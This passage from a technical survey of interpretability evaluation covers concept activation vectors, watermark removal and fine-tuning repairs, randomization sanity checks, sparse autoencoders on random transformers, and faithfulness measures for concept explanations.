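$$(\beta, \beta) \;\text{ without the mark} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1 + \beta, \beta) \;\text{ with it}$$

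The first activation alone is a poor detector, because a high value could come from the mark or from a bright picture. Subtracting the second activation cancels the brightness and leaves exactly 1 with the mark and 0 without it. The ideal detector is therefore $(1, -1)$, although the mark moves the activations along $(1, 0)$.

The difference matters when someone moves the activations along the vector. A marked picture with $\beta = 0$ has activations $(1, 0)$. Subtracting $(1, 0)$ gives $(0, 0)$, the activations of the clean picture. Subtracting enough of the detector's vector to bring the detector's output to zero gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The detector no longer detects the mark, but half of the mark's effect on the first activation remains, and the activations now match those of a brighter picture.

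TCAV normally uses the detector's vector, so it can go wrong in the same way. If a network's score depends only on the second activation, the watermark has no effect on it. Yet a step along $(1, -1)$ lowers the score for every picture, so TCAV would report a strong negative influence. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this false positive in a similar two-dimensional example. Its alternative is the pattern-based vector, the average activation of pictures with the concept minus the average of pictures without it. If brightness is unrelated to the mark, it averages out and the result is $(1, 0)$.

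If marked pictures are also brighter on average, the pattern-based vector points partly towards brightness, as the difference of averages for colour pointed partly towards orientation in the coloured-bars example. This may also matter for the chess pieces, since only rooks carried the mark in training.

### Removing the watermark

To correct the chess network, Doumanoglou and colleagues changed the activations $x$ at each position to

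$$x' = \text{ReLU}(x - m\,k\,\hat{s})$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the learned vector for the mark's effect and $m$, between 0 and 1, is the detector's confidence that the mark is there. The step length $k$ brings the detector's reading down to its average for positions without the mark, and ReLU replaces negative activations with zero. They didn't retrain the network. The table gives the share of pictures it classified correctly.

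| Test pictures | All | Bishops | Knights | Rooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, before | 93% | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Clean, after | 92% | 95% | 100% | 82% |
| Marked, before | 34% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Marked, after | 65% | 50% | 72% | 73% |
| Both sets, before | 64% | 48% | 48% | 96% |
| Both sets, after | 78% | 73% | 86% | 77% |

The correction nearly doubled accuracy on marked pictures and appeared to lower accuracy on clean ones by only one percentage point. However, accuracy on clean rooks fell by ten points, which a gain for knights partly offset in the average. The dataset has only 210 pictures and the test set about 22 rooks, so that drop amounts to two pictures and could be chance. The drop for marked rooks, from 100 to 73 per cent, is harder to attribute to chance, and 73 per cent is well below the 92 per cent that the network achieved on clean rooks before the correction. After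 the correction, the network still classified 30 per cent of the marked bishops as rooks, so the correction left too much of the mark in some pictures while removing too much of something else from others.

As a control, they repeated the correction with ten random vectors and the same $k$. Nine did not improve results on marked pictures, and one improved them by 15 points, compared with 31 for the learned vector. The layer has only 16 channels, so a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.25 with any given direction, which may explain the one partial success. The detector's own vector brought no improvement, which is consistent with the two-activation example.

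The learned vector also had a cosine of 0.99 with the pattern-based vector for the watermark. That is a good result for a method without labels, but both vectors are estimates. If both come from training pictures in which only rooks have the mark, both may include some features of rooks. The marked test pictures are copies of the clean ones with the word added, so Doumanoglou and colleagues could have compared their vector with the change in activations that the word causes.

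### Comparing vectors with a known change

Pahde and colleagues made that comparison on three datasets. They put a timestamp on 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20 per cent of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups. The third dataset, FunnyBirds, consists of computer-drawn birds. They gave each of its ten classes one defining part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose the other parts at random, so that a network had to use the defining part to identify the class.

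If $a(x_i^+)$ and $a(x_i^-)$ are the activations for picture $i$ with and without the concept, the alignment of a vector $v$ is

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(v,\; a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. A value of 1 means that the concept shifts every picture exactly along $v$. In VGG16, an older image network, the pattern-based vectors had the higher alignment at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets. The classifier-based vectors were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. An analyst who chose between vectors by classification accuracy, the usual check on a CAV, would therefore have chosen the wrong one for measuring influence.

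Those results are in plots, but *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for a ResNet18 on two marks, a green box in FunnyBirds pictures and a light reflection pasted onto skin photographs.

| Pictures used to find the vector | Box, pattern | Box, classifier | Reflection, pattern | Reflection, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
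| Existing dataset | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The top row favours the pattern-based vector almost by construction. With edited pairs, the difference of averages is the average of the individual changes, and the alignment measures how close a vector is to changes of the same kind, so hardly any single vector could do better. The 0.82 mainly measures how similar the changes are from picture to picture, much like the rank-one figure for textures and contrast.

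The bottom row is a fairer test, and the pattern-based vector still performs better. This test is also closer to practice, since an analyst who finds a suspicious mark usually has pictures that happen to contain it, not exact pairs. In this test, the alignment for the green box falls from 0.82 to 0.56, presumably because the marked and unmarked pictures also differ in other ways.

Pahde and colleagues also checked whether better vectors give better TCAV scores on FunnyBirds. The networks must use the parts that define each class, so the researchers counted a score as better the further it was from 0.5. The pattern-based vectors reached the maximum distance in all three networks, while the classifier-based ones reached it only in ResNet18. But this test can only catch a method that misses a concept the network uses. TCAV scores for an irrelevant concept also tend towards 0 or 1, as the coloured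 bars showed, so they would pass too.

### Repair by fine-tuning

A vector's alignment doesn't show whether the network depends on it, so Pahde and colleagues also tried to correct their networks. They trained each one for another ten epochs with an added penalty,

$$L = \big(\nabla h(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $h$ is the part of the network above the layer and $a$ is the layer's activations. This is the square of the conceptual sensitivity, so the network learns not to respond to small steps along $v$. If $v$ misses the mark's effect, the network can satisfy the penalty and go on using the mark. They then measured accuracy on clean test pictures and on copies that all had the mark. In the table, "classifier" is a support vector machine, the most common choice for CAVs.

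| Network and mark | Clean: before | Clean: classifier | Clean: pattern | Marked: before | Marked: classifier | Marked: pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet, timestamp | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
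| ResNet18, brightness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet, brightness | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The pattern-based vector recovered more accuracy on marked pictures in five of the six cases. The exception was brightness in ResNet18, and Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals correlated with the mark may explain it.

Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so some of the recovery might have happened with any vector. The classifier-based vector partly controls for this, because it went through the same procedure. The comparison is cleanest for the timestamp in VGG16, where every method ended up with the same penalty strength. In most other cases, the strength that worked best on validation data differed between methods, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

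The table also shows that, in ResNet18, repair with the pattern-based vector raised accuracy on timestamped pictures by 19 points but lowered it on clean ones by 8. This vector was better than the other at removing the mark, but it also did more damage. With 1 per cent of one class marked in training, most pictures that such a network processes will be clean, so the repair could easily make it worse overall.

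For real marks in the skin photographs, such as plasters, the choice of vector made little difference. Two of the three networks hardly depended on the plasters before repair, and when there is little to repair, good and bad vectors give similar results.

### Perfect recovery from a broken network

Bareeva and colleagues report a much worse case. They trained networks on two classes of FunnyBirds and put the green box on a third of the training pictures of class 0, which they relabelled as class 1. The networks learned to answer "class 1" when they saw the box. To remove this dependence without retraining, the standard method replaces each picture's component along the vector with the average for unmarked pictures:

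$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - \bar{a}^-)\big)$$

where $v$ has length one and $\bar{a}^-$ is the average activation of unmarked pictures. In ResNet18, this raised accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1 to 100 per cent. It lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 98.8 to 40.1 per cent.

The F1 score, their other measure, shows that the network called every picture class 0. It was 28.6 on clean pictures, which is exactly what that answer scores when class 0 makes up 40.1 per cent of them. All the pictures with the box belonged to class 0, so the same answer gave a perfect result there. The method apparently made VGG16 call everything class 1, which would explain its accuracy of 59.9 per cent on clean pictures and zero on marked ones.

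The vector in ResNet18 was the pattern-based one from edited pairs, and it was estimated fairly well, with an alignment of 0.82. But clean pictures of class 1 also had high values along it. A network that predicts class 1 whenever the box is present may well represent the box partly as evidence for that class. A vector can therefore match the mark's effect closely and still be impossible to remove safely. The reflection had a similar problem, because pale skin and white patches also had high values along its vector.

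Bareeva and colleagues propose to apply the correction only when a detector finds the mark. In ResNet18, this gave 97.6 per cent on clean pictures and 97.0 per cent on marked ones. This protects clean pictures because they are left uncorrected, but it doesn't separate the box from class 1. Without marked pictures of class 1 in the test set, one can't tell a repaired network from one that outputs "class 0" whenever the detector fires. The chess correction also depends on a detector, so its good average on clean pictures is weak evidence about the vector it removes. The marked rooks, where the largest losses occurred, are more informative.

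### Controls for a repair

Removing a random direction is a necessary control, but the green box example shows why it isn't enough. Any vector that pushes pictures from class 1 towards class 0 would have "recovered" the marked pictures, even if it had nothing to do with the box. Similarly, subtracting a general "rook" direction from the chess network might restore the correct classification of many marked bishops and knights. Random vectors rarely point in such a direction, so they can't rule this out. A stricter control would use the average difference between unmarked rooks and the other pieces, with the same step length. If that vector recovered as much accuracy as the watermark's vector, the recovery would be little evidence that the watermark's vector points at the watermark. Ten random vectors are also few, since a vector no better than random would still beat all ten once in eleven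 tries.

A test set with the mark in every class, with accuracy measured separately for each class, would show whether a repair only moved errors from one class to another. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) used such a test set for handwritten digits in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*. They put one of three watermarks (a stripe, a dotted line in varying places or a small signature) on every 6 in the training data, but spread the mark evenly over all ten digits in the test data.

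Their method describes each picture as a sum of small image fragments and measures how much each fragment contributes to the prediction. They removed the fragments that overlapped most with the watermark from the training pictures, retrained the network and repeated everything with five random seeds. They also retrained networks with nothing removed, to show the effect of retraining alone, and others on data that never had a watermark, to show the best possible result. Their repair came within 0.7 percentage points of that best result for all three watermarks. Four of the five rival methods did not improve on the original network for the stripe and the dotted line, and the pictures they produced were distorted or patched with grey.

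The experiment excluded TCAV because it has no direct way to remove a concept from a picture. It also used a mask of the watermark's true position to choose which fragments to remove, so it doesn't show that the method would have found the watermark without it. But the evenly marked test set and both reference networks would work just as well for testing a repair that removes a CAV from the activations.

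## Randomizing the model, the labels and the explanation

Planting a concept or editing an input takes a lot of work, and it tests a method only on the concepts that someone chose to plant or edit. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that need neither. Both tests destroy what a network has learned and check whether its explanations change. If an explanation stays the same, it can't have described what the network learned.

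### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces trained weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues ran it in three ways. They randomized all layers at once, randomized layers cumulatively from the output layer down, and randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others trained. Each time, they compared an image's new saliency map with the original. A map should change when the weights do. For example, the plain gradient of $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation.

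The label test compared the saliency maps of two networks, one trained on the real labels and one on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it gave the assigned label to more than 95 per cent of its training pictures. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation looks the same for a network trained on these and one trained on the correct diagnoses, it can't be about the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

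The tests used Inception v3, a network for ordinary photographs, and smaller networks for digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, the maps from these two methods barely changed even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without a trained network.

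Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. For example, suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 4, where 0 is a black background. If the trained network's gradient is $(2, -1, 3, -2)$, the product is $(0, 0, 15, -8)$. With random weights, the gradient might be $(-1, 3, -2, 1)$ and the product $(0, 0, -10, 4)$. The order of the pixels is reversed if we keep the signs, but it is the same if we ignore them, because the background stays at zero whatever the weights are.

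Adebayo and colleagues found something similar in real maps. The bird in one of their pictures remained visible after they randomized many layers. The rank correlation of the absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. A method can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the analyst keeps the signs.

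Failing these tests is strong evidence against a method, at least for uses that depend on what the network learned. Passing them is much weaker evidence in its favor, because a method that drew a new random pattern for every network would pass both.

### Why noisy maps do well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a version of this objection. It concerns the structural similarity index, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. The index compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

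$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and $C$ is 0.001. If the maps agree fairly well, with a covariance of 0.03, the factor is 0.75. If they are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is 0.01. Low similarity counts as success in the weight test, so noise gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in common image networks look a lot like noise, which may be part of the reason why the plain gradient did so well.

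Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomization. Suppose we randomize only the upper layers and write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the random upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of lake in the background, $g$ can't respond to it either, so the lake should get no importance before or after the randomization. They found this pattern in VGG16, where the lake and the grass stayed unimportant while the outline of a fish and the features of a face remained prominent. They add that channels with large activations are likely to contribute strongly to the output even when the weights above them are random.

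Randomizing one layer hardly changes the output of some networks. ResNet-34, for example, has skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomized one of its layers, the class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones. An explanation map that changed completely would have been misleading, because the network had changed only a little.

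They began this work because an occlusion test and the weight test ranked the methods differently. In the occlusion test, they blurred patches of a picture and checked whether the class probability fell most for the patches that a map rated important. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input in this test, but did worse than all three in the weight test.

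Their arguments explain why a good map may change little at first, but they don't justify guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same maps even when all the weights, and therefore $\phi$, were random. Guided backpropagation may have succeeded in the occlusion test because it highlights outlines, which are useful to almost any image network. Blurring them would lower the class probability even if an edge detector had chosen the patches. Running an edge detector through the same test would help to check this explanation.

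### What the tests mean for a concept vector

TCAV's own significance test randomizes the images used to compute the vector, but not the network. Nicolson and colleagues report that the test's random CAVs often have an average TCAV score very close to 0.5, but this doesn't show whether the score depends on what the network has learned. We found no published use of the weight test on TCAV in a brief search, but we can work out what to expect.

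A random network can encode a concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. The paper reports a similar false discovery in BERT with random weights, where a simple classifier trained on the activations could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. A random network still produces different activations for "terrible" and "wonderful", which is almost all the classifier needs. Random image filters likewise respond differently to stripes and to a plain wall, so we should expect to find a usable CAV for stripes in a random network. But any systematic link between stripes and the "zebra" score should disappear.

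If we randomize only the layers above the CAV, the gradient changes but the activations and the CAV stay the same, apart from the usual variation in the CAV between runs. If we randomize the layers below, the activations change and we have to train a new CAV. The gradient usually changes too, because the upper layers now receive activations unlike those they were trained on. It stays the same if the upper layers are linear, because their gradient doesn't depend on the input.

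We can learn almost nothing from the TCAV score of a single random network. The average over many random networks would be about 0.5, but a single network often has a different score. Suppose the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the upper part of the network is linear. With the random weights $(-0.5, 1.2)$, every picture has a sensitivity of $-0.3 + 0.96 = 0.66$, so the TCAV score is 1. With $(0.9, -1.1)$, every picture has a sensitivity of $0.54 - 0.88 = -0.34$, so the score is 0. If the trained network also had a score of 1, the first draw would suggest that TCAV doesn't depend on the weights, and the second that it depends on them completely.

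*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test that compares the trained network with many random ones. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. For TCAV, this would only work with the sizes of the sensitivities, not the TCAV score. If half of the random networks score 1, a score of 1 for the trained network would not be significant, however much that network relies on stripes.

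Doubling the weights of a linear upper part doubles the size of every sensitivity. Dividing by the length of the gradient removes this effect and leaves the cosine between the gradient and the CAV. In a layer with 2,048 activations, the cosine between a CAV and a random direction has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so a cosine of 0.1 in the trained network would stand out, at 4.5 standard deviations from zero.

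A positive sensitivity to stripes may be correct even for a random network. The network has learned nothing, but adding stripes to a picture will still change its output, and by chance this may raise the "zebra" score for most pictures. To call the positive sensitivity a false positive, we would have to add stripes to the pictures and show that the score doesn't rise.

Pfau and colleagues said they avoided untrained networks because CAVs from these networks are often less accurate. A poorly estimated vector varies more from run to run, so its scores are less likely to pass a significance test. TCAV could therefore produce fewer false positives in an untrained network than in a trained one just because the untrained network's vectors were less accurate.

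Randomizing only the layers above the CAV avoids this, because it leaves the vector as accurate as before. Binder and colleagues' results suggest randomizing all of those layers, since a network with skip connections may barely change if we randomize only one. Randomly rotating the activations also avoids the problem, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests it for language models as an alternative that takes little compute. A linear classifier can separate the rotated activations exactly as well as the original ones, but the upper layers can no longer use them as they learned to.

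The label test works differently because the network is still trained. Suppose there are ten classes with 1,000 pictures each, and a tenth of all the pictures contain stripes, most of them zebras. After shuffling, each label has about 100 striped pictures, give or take nine, so stripes are almost useless for predicting the label "zebra". The network may still use stripes to memorise individual pictures, but this should raise the "zebra" score for some pictures and lower it for others. We would therefore expect nonzero sensitivities with no consistent sign.

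However, passing this test wouldn't show much about TCAV's main weakness. Shuffling all the labels makes every concept useless at once, but analysts usually need to distinguish useful concepts from useless ones in the same network. TCAV failed to do this with the coloured bars.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers have run the weight test on sparse autoencoders, which look for concepts without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate a layer's activations $x$ as

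$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where each $d_j$ is a direction from a large learned dictionary and $z_j$ is the strength of that direction in the current input. Most of the strengths are zero for any one input. Each direction plays a role similar to a CAV, except that nobody has named it yet. A language model usually supplies the name after reading the texts for which $z_j$ is largest.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used each trained model, the same model before training, and two versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance. One of these two versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input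 tokens (words or parts of words). As a control, they also ran the trained model with new random noise in place of every embedding, so the same token was represented differently each time it appeared.

The names were scored using a second language model, which was given a direction's name and some texts with marked words and had to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the direction. The test used a sample of 100 directions per autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was larger for small models, which agrees with earlier work that found clear differences in single-layer models.

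The scores may be right. One direction in the untrained model was active on the word "papers", and its name correctly described this. The untrained model encodes that word because each word has its own embedding, so the correct name doesn't show that the model learned anything about papers. Other names were poor. In one of the randomized models, a direction was active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but its name described people or entities with authority over something.

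Heap and colleagues could tell the trained and random models apart with a different measure, the entropy of a direction's activity across tokens. The entropy is zero if a direction is active on only one token, and three bits if it is equally active on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some directions had both high entropy and good names. In the random models it stayed lower, because most directions responded to one token or a few. The control also had high entropy, so high entropy indicates an abstract concept only if the direction also has a name that fits.

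This experiment tests whether directions have names that fit, not whether the model uses those directions. Its closest measure of use was the increase in the model's prediction error when the autoencoder's approximation replaced the real activations. Heap and colleagues point out that this measure only makes sense for the trained model, since a random model predicts badly anyway. Their results show that good names aren't evidence of learned concepts, but they can't show how an importance score would behave in a random model.

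### Random directions in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the explanation and left the language model unchanged. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each direction is active, and a decoder, which contains the directions. In one baseline, they fixed the directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so the encoder could learn only its thresholds. In a third, they let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

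They ran these baselines mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. They also used Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of the names | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Match with known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row, which matters most for practical use, measures whether editing the autoencoder's directions can change a specific fact in the model's output. The partly random autoencoders did as well as the trained ones on this test, which suggests that a successful edit doesn't prove an analyst has found the model's own concept.

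None of the baselines is completely random, however. With fixed directions, the encoder can still learn when to activate each one, and with a fixed encoder, the directions can still adapt. The third baseline is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $r$ and otherwise free. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, so almost any given concept direction is nearly at right angles to $r$. Training can therefore give $d$ a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept. Even the best of the dictionary's 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. Good results for the third baseline show that small-looking adjustments are enough, not that random directions are.

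Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on data where they knew the true directions. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of these autoencoders found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK found 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the common ones.

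This is good evidence that a close approximation doesn't guarantee the right concepts. The percentages may not carry over to real models, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions are very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.1, compared with 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions, so each active direction interferes more with the others.

### Randomizing what a faithfulness measure scores

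Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, used random explanations to test measures for scoring explanations. They looked at methods that find several vectors for each class and give each vector an importance. One way to score such an explanation is to estimate the network's output from it and check how close the estimate is to the actual output. They call the formula for this estimate a surrogate.

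They needed an explanation that was certain to be right, and they took it from the network's final layer. If $h$ is the layer's input and $w_i$ is its list of weights for class $i$, the class score is, apart from a constant,

$$y_i = h \cdot w_i = \|w_i\| \left( h \cdot \frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|} \right)$$

The perfect explanation for class $i$ is therefore a single vector, $w_i / \|w_i\|$, with an importance of $\|w_i\|$. Kumar and Ahuja then made two worse explanations. In one, they kept the vectors but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1. In the other, they drew the vectors at random as well. A working measure should give the perfect explanation the best score and the fully random one the worst.

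They compared three measures. ICE-Eval, which comes from a concept method called ICE, uses the concept vectors to reconstruct the layer's input, then feeds the result into the network's own final layer. C-SHAP-Eval, from the inventors of ConceptSHAP, trains a small network to do the reconstruction. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF (short for surrogate faithfulness), doesn't reconstruct anything. It calculates the class score directly as

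$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

where $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance of concept $k$ for class $i$ and $p_{i,k}$ is how strongly the concept is present in the input.

A small example shows why the importances matter to SURF but not to ICE-Eval. Suppose $h = (2, 1)$ and the weights for a class are $(3, 4)$, so the true score is 10. The perfect explanation has the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an importance of 5. The concept's presence is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so SURF estimates the score as $5 \times 2 = 10$. If the importance is a random 0.3, SURF's estimate falls to 0.6. ICE-Eval reconstructs the input as $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$ and applies the network's weights, which gives $3 \times 1.2 + 4 \times 1.6 = 10$. This calculation doesn't use the importance, so randomizing it can't change the result. C-SHAP-Eval doesn't use the importance either.

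Kumar and Ahuja ran the check on a ResNet50 adapted to photographs of 101 kinds of object. The table gives the share of pictures for which the surrogate predicted the same class as the network, and the error in the surrogate's probabilities. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | ICE-Eval: same class | ICE-Eval: error | C-SHAP-Eval: same class | C-SHAP-Eval: error | SURF: same class | SURF: error |
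|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.000 | 9.0% | 0.865 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 0.000 | 9.0% | 0.865 | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| All random | 3.3% | 0.882 | 97.6% | 0.125 | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. ICE-Eval gave a perfect score to random importances, and C-SHAP-Eval scored the fully random explanation higher than the perfect one.

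The C-SHAP-Eval result is probably a failure of training. Its small network could have learned a perfect surrogate in this set-up by multiplying each presence by one fixed vector $u$ with $w_i \cdot u = \|w_i\|$ for all 101 classes. Such a vector generally exists in 2,048 dimensions. Kumar and Ahuja used a high starting learning rate of 0.1, which may have kept the network from learning it. The measure is insensitive to importances regardless of how well the network trains.

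SURF's success is also less impressive than it looks. The perfect explanation has the same form as SURF's formula, so its error had to be zero. The large error for random importances may come mostly from their small size. On average, SURF's score for the correct class was off by 83 per cent of its true value, presumably because the random importances, which lie between 0 and 1, are much smaller than the real ones. If the correct class has a score of 10 and the other 100 classes have 0, its probability is over 99 per cent. If the score shrinks to 1.7, the class still comes first, but its probability is only about 5 per cent. Giving every concept an importance of 0.5 might produce a similar error without any randomness. Shuffling the true importances among the classes would be a stricter test, because it keeps their sizes.

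Kumar and Ahuja left out measures that delete concepts in order of importance and record how much the output changes. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it, and that the altered activations can be as far outside what the network was trained on as pictures with something cut out. These objections are reasonable, but deletion measures do use the importances, at least to set the order, which random importances would change. They might therefore have passed part of the check.

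### Existing methods beside a random explanation

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to score seven existing methods, each with five concepts per class. The table shows the results for the same ResNet50, along with those for the fully random explanation from the earlier check.

| Method | Error in class scores | Error in probabilities | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
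| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| All random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Four had a larger average error in the class scores than the random explanation. But two of these, ICE and CRAFT, almost always led to the same class as the network, which a random explanation hardly ever did. Both clearly carry information about the network that SURF's error measures mostly miss.

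ICE does poorly partly because SURF treats every importance as a coefficient. ICE takes its importances from TCAV, which gives a concept with a strong negative influence a score of 0, so SURF leaves the concept out instead of subtracting it. With a linear final layer, a single TCAV run can return only 0 or 1. ICE's poor result is therefore good evidence against using TCAV scores as coefficients, but Kim and colleagues never proposed that.

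MCD and HU-MCD had an advantage here. They represent each concept by several vectors, and Kumar and Ahuja set the importance of each vector $v$ to $w_i \cdot v$, which is the coefficient that SURF needs. Kumar and Ahuja removed the part of the activations outside the concepts, because a user can't interpret it, but part of the gap between these methods and ICE may still come from the choice of importances rather than the concepts. Setting the importances of ICE's vectors in the same way would show how large that part is.

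Most of these methods find the vectors for "zebra" using only pictures that the network classifies as zebras, while SURF uses those vectors to calculate the "zebra" score of every picture, including pictures of chairs. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one of the main reasons for the large errors. It is a limitation for anyone who wants to know why the network did not choose "zebra", but it matters less to someone who only wants to understand its zebra predictions.

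The ranking was broadly similar in other networks, though MCD rather than the sparse autoencoder had the smallest error in a network that predicts attributes of faces. In a network that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

Using more concepts didn't reliably improve the results. Kumar and Ahuja expected a longer list to describe the network more completely, but only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved slightly or got worse. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts and less faithful with many, although its inventors had claimed an advantage over MCD based on a deletion measure.

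SURF works only at the final layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activations. Anyone with access to the weights can calculate a vector's exact effect on a class score there as $w_i \cdot v$, without a concept method. Analysts mostly need TCAV at earlier layers, where the effect differs from picture to picture and no such formula exists. Kumar and Ahuja leave extending SURF to those layers for future work. Randomizing the importances is just as easy at an earlier layer, but it can only change a measure whose calculation includes the importances.

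## Whether concept scores help people find planted spurious signals

In the tests described so far, whoever ran the test knew which concept to ask about, but someone who has to approve another team's network for use in a hospital usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined whether explanations would help such a person. They compared explanations of networks that depended on a planted signal with those of networks that didn't, and then showed explanations to 200 people, only some of whom knew there might be a signal.

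### Networks that depend on a tag, stripes or a blur

The three tasks were to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of growth, to grade arthritis of the knee from 0 to 4, and to tell ten breeds of dog apart. Adebayo and colleagues added a signal to the training pictures of a single class, such as the pre-puberty hands, so that a network could identify that class from the signal. The signals were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background.

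To confirm that a network had learned to depend on the signal, they took clean pictures that the network did not assign to class $j$, the class that went with the signal. They added the signal to each picture and counted how often the prediction changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^+) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class for the clean picture and $x^+$ is the same picture with the signal. If adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 900 of 1,000 such X-rays, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

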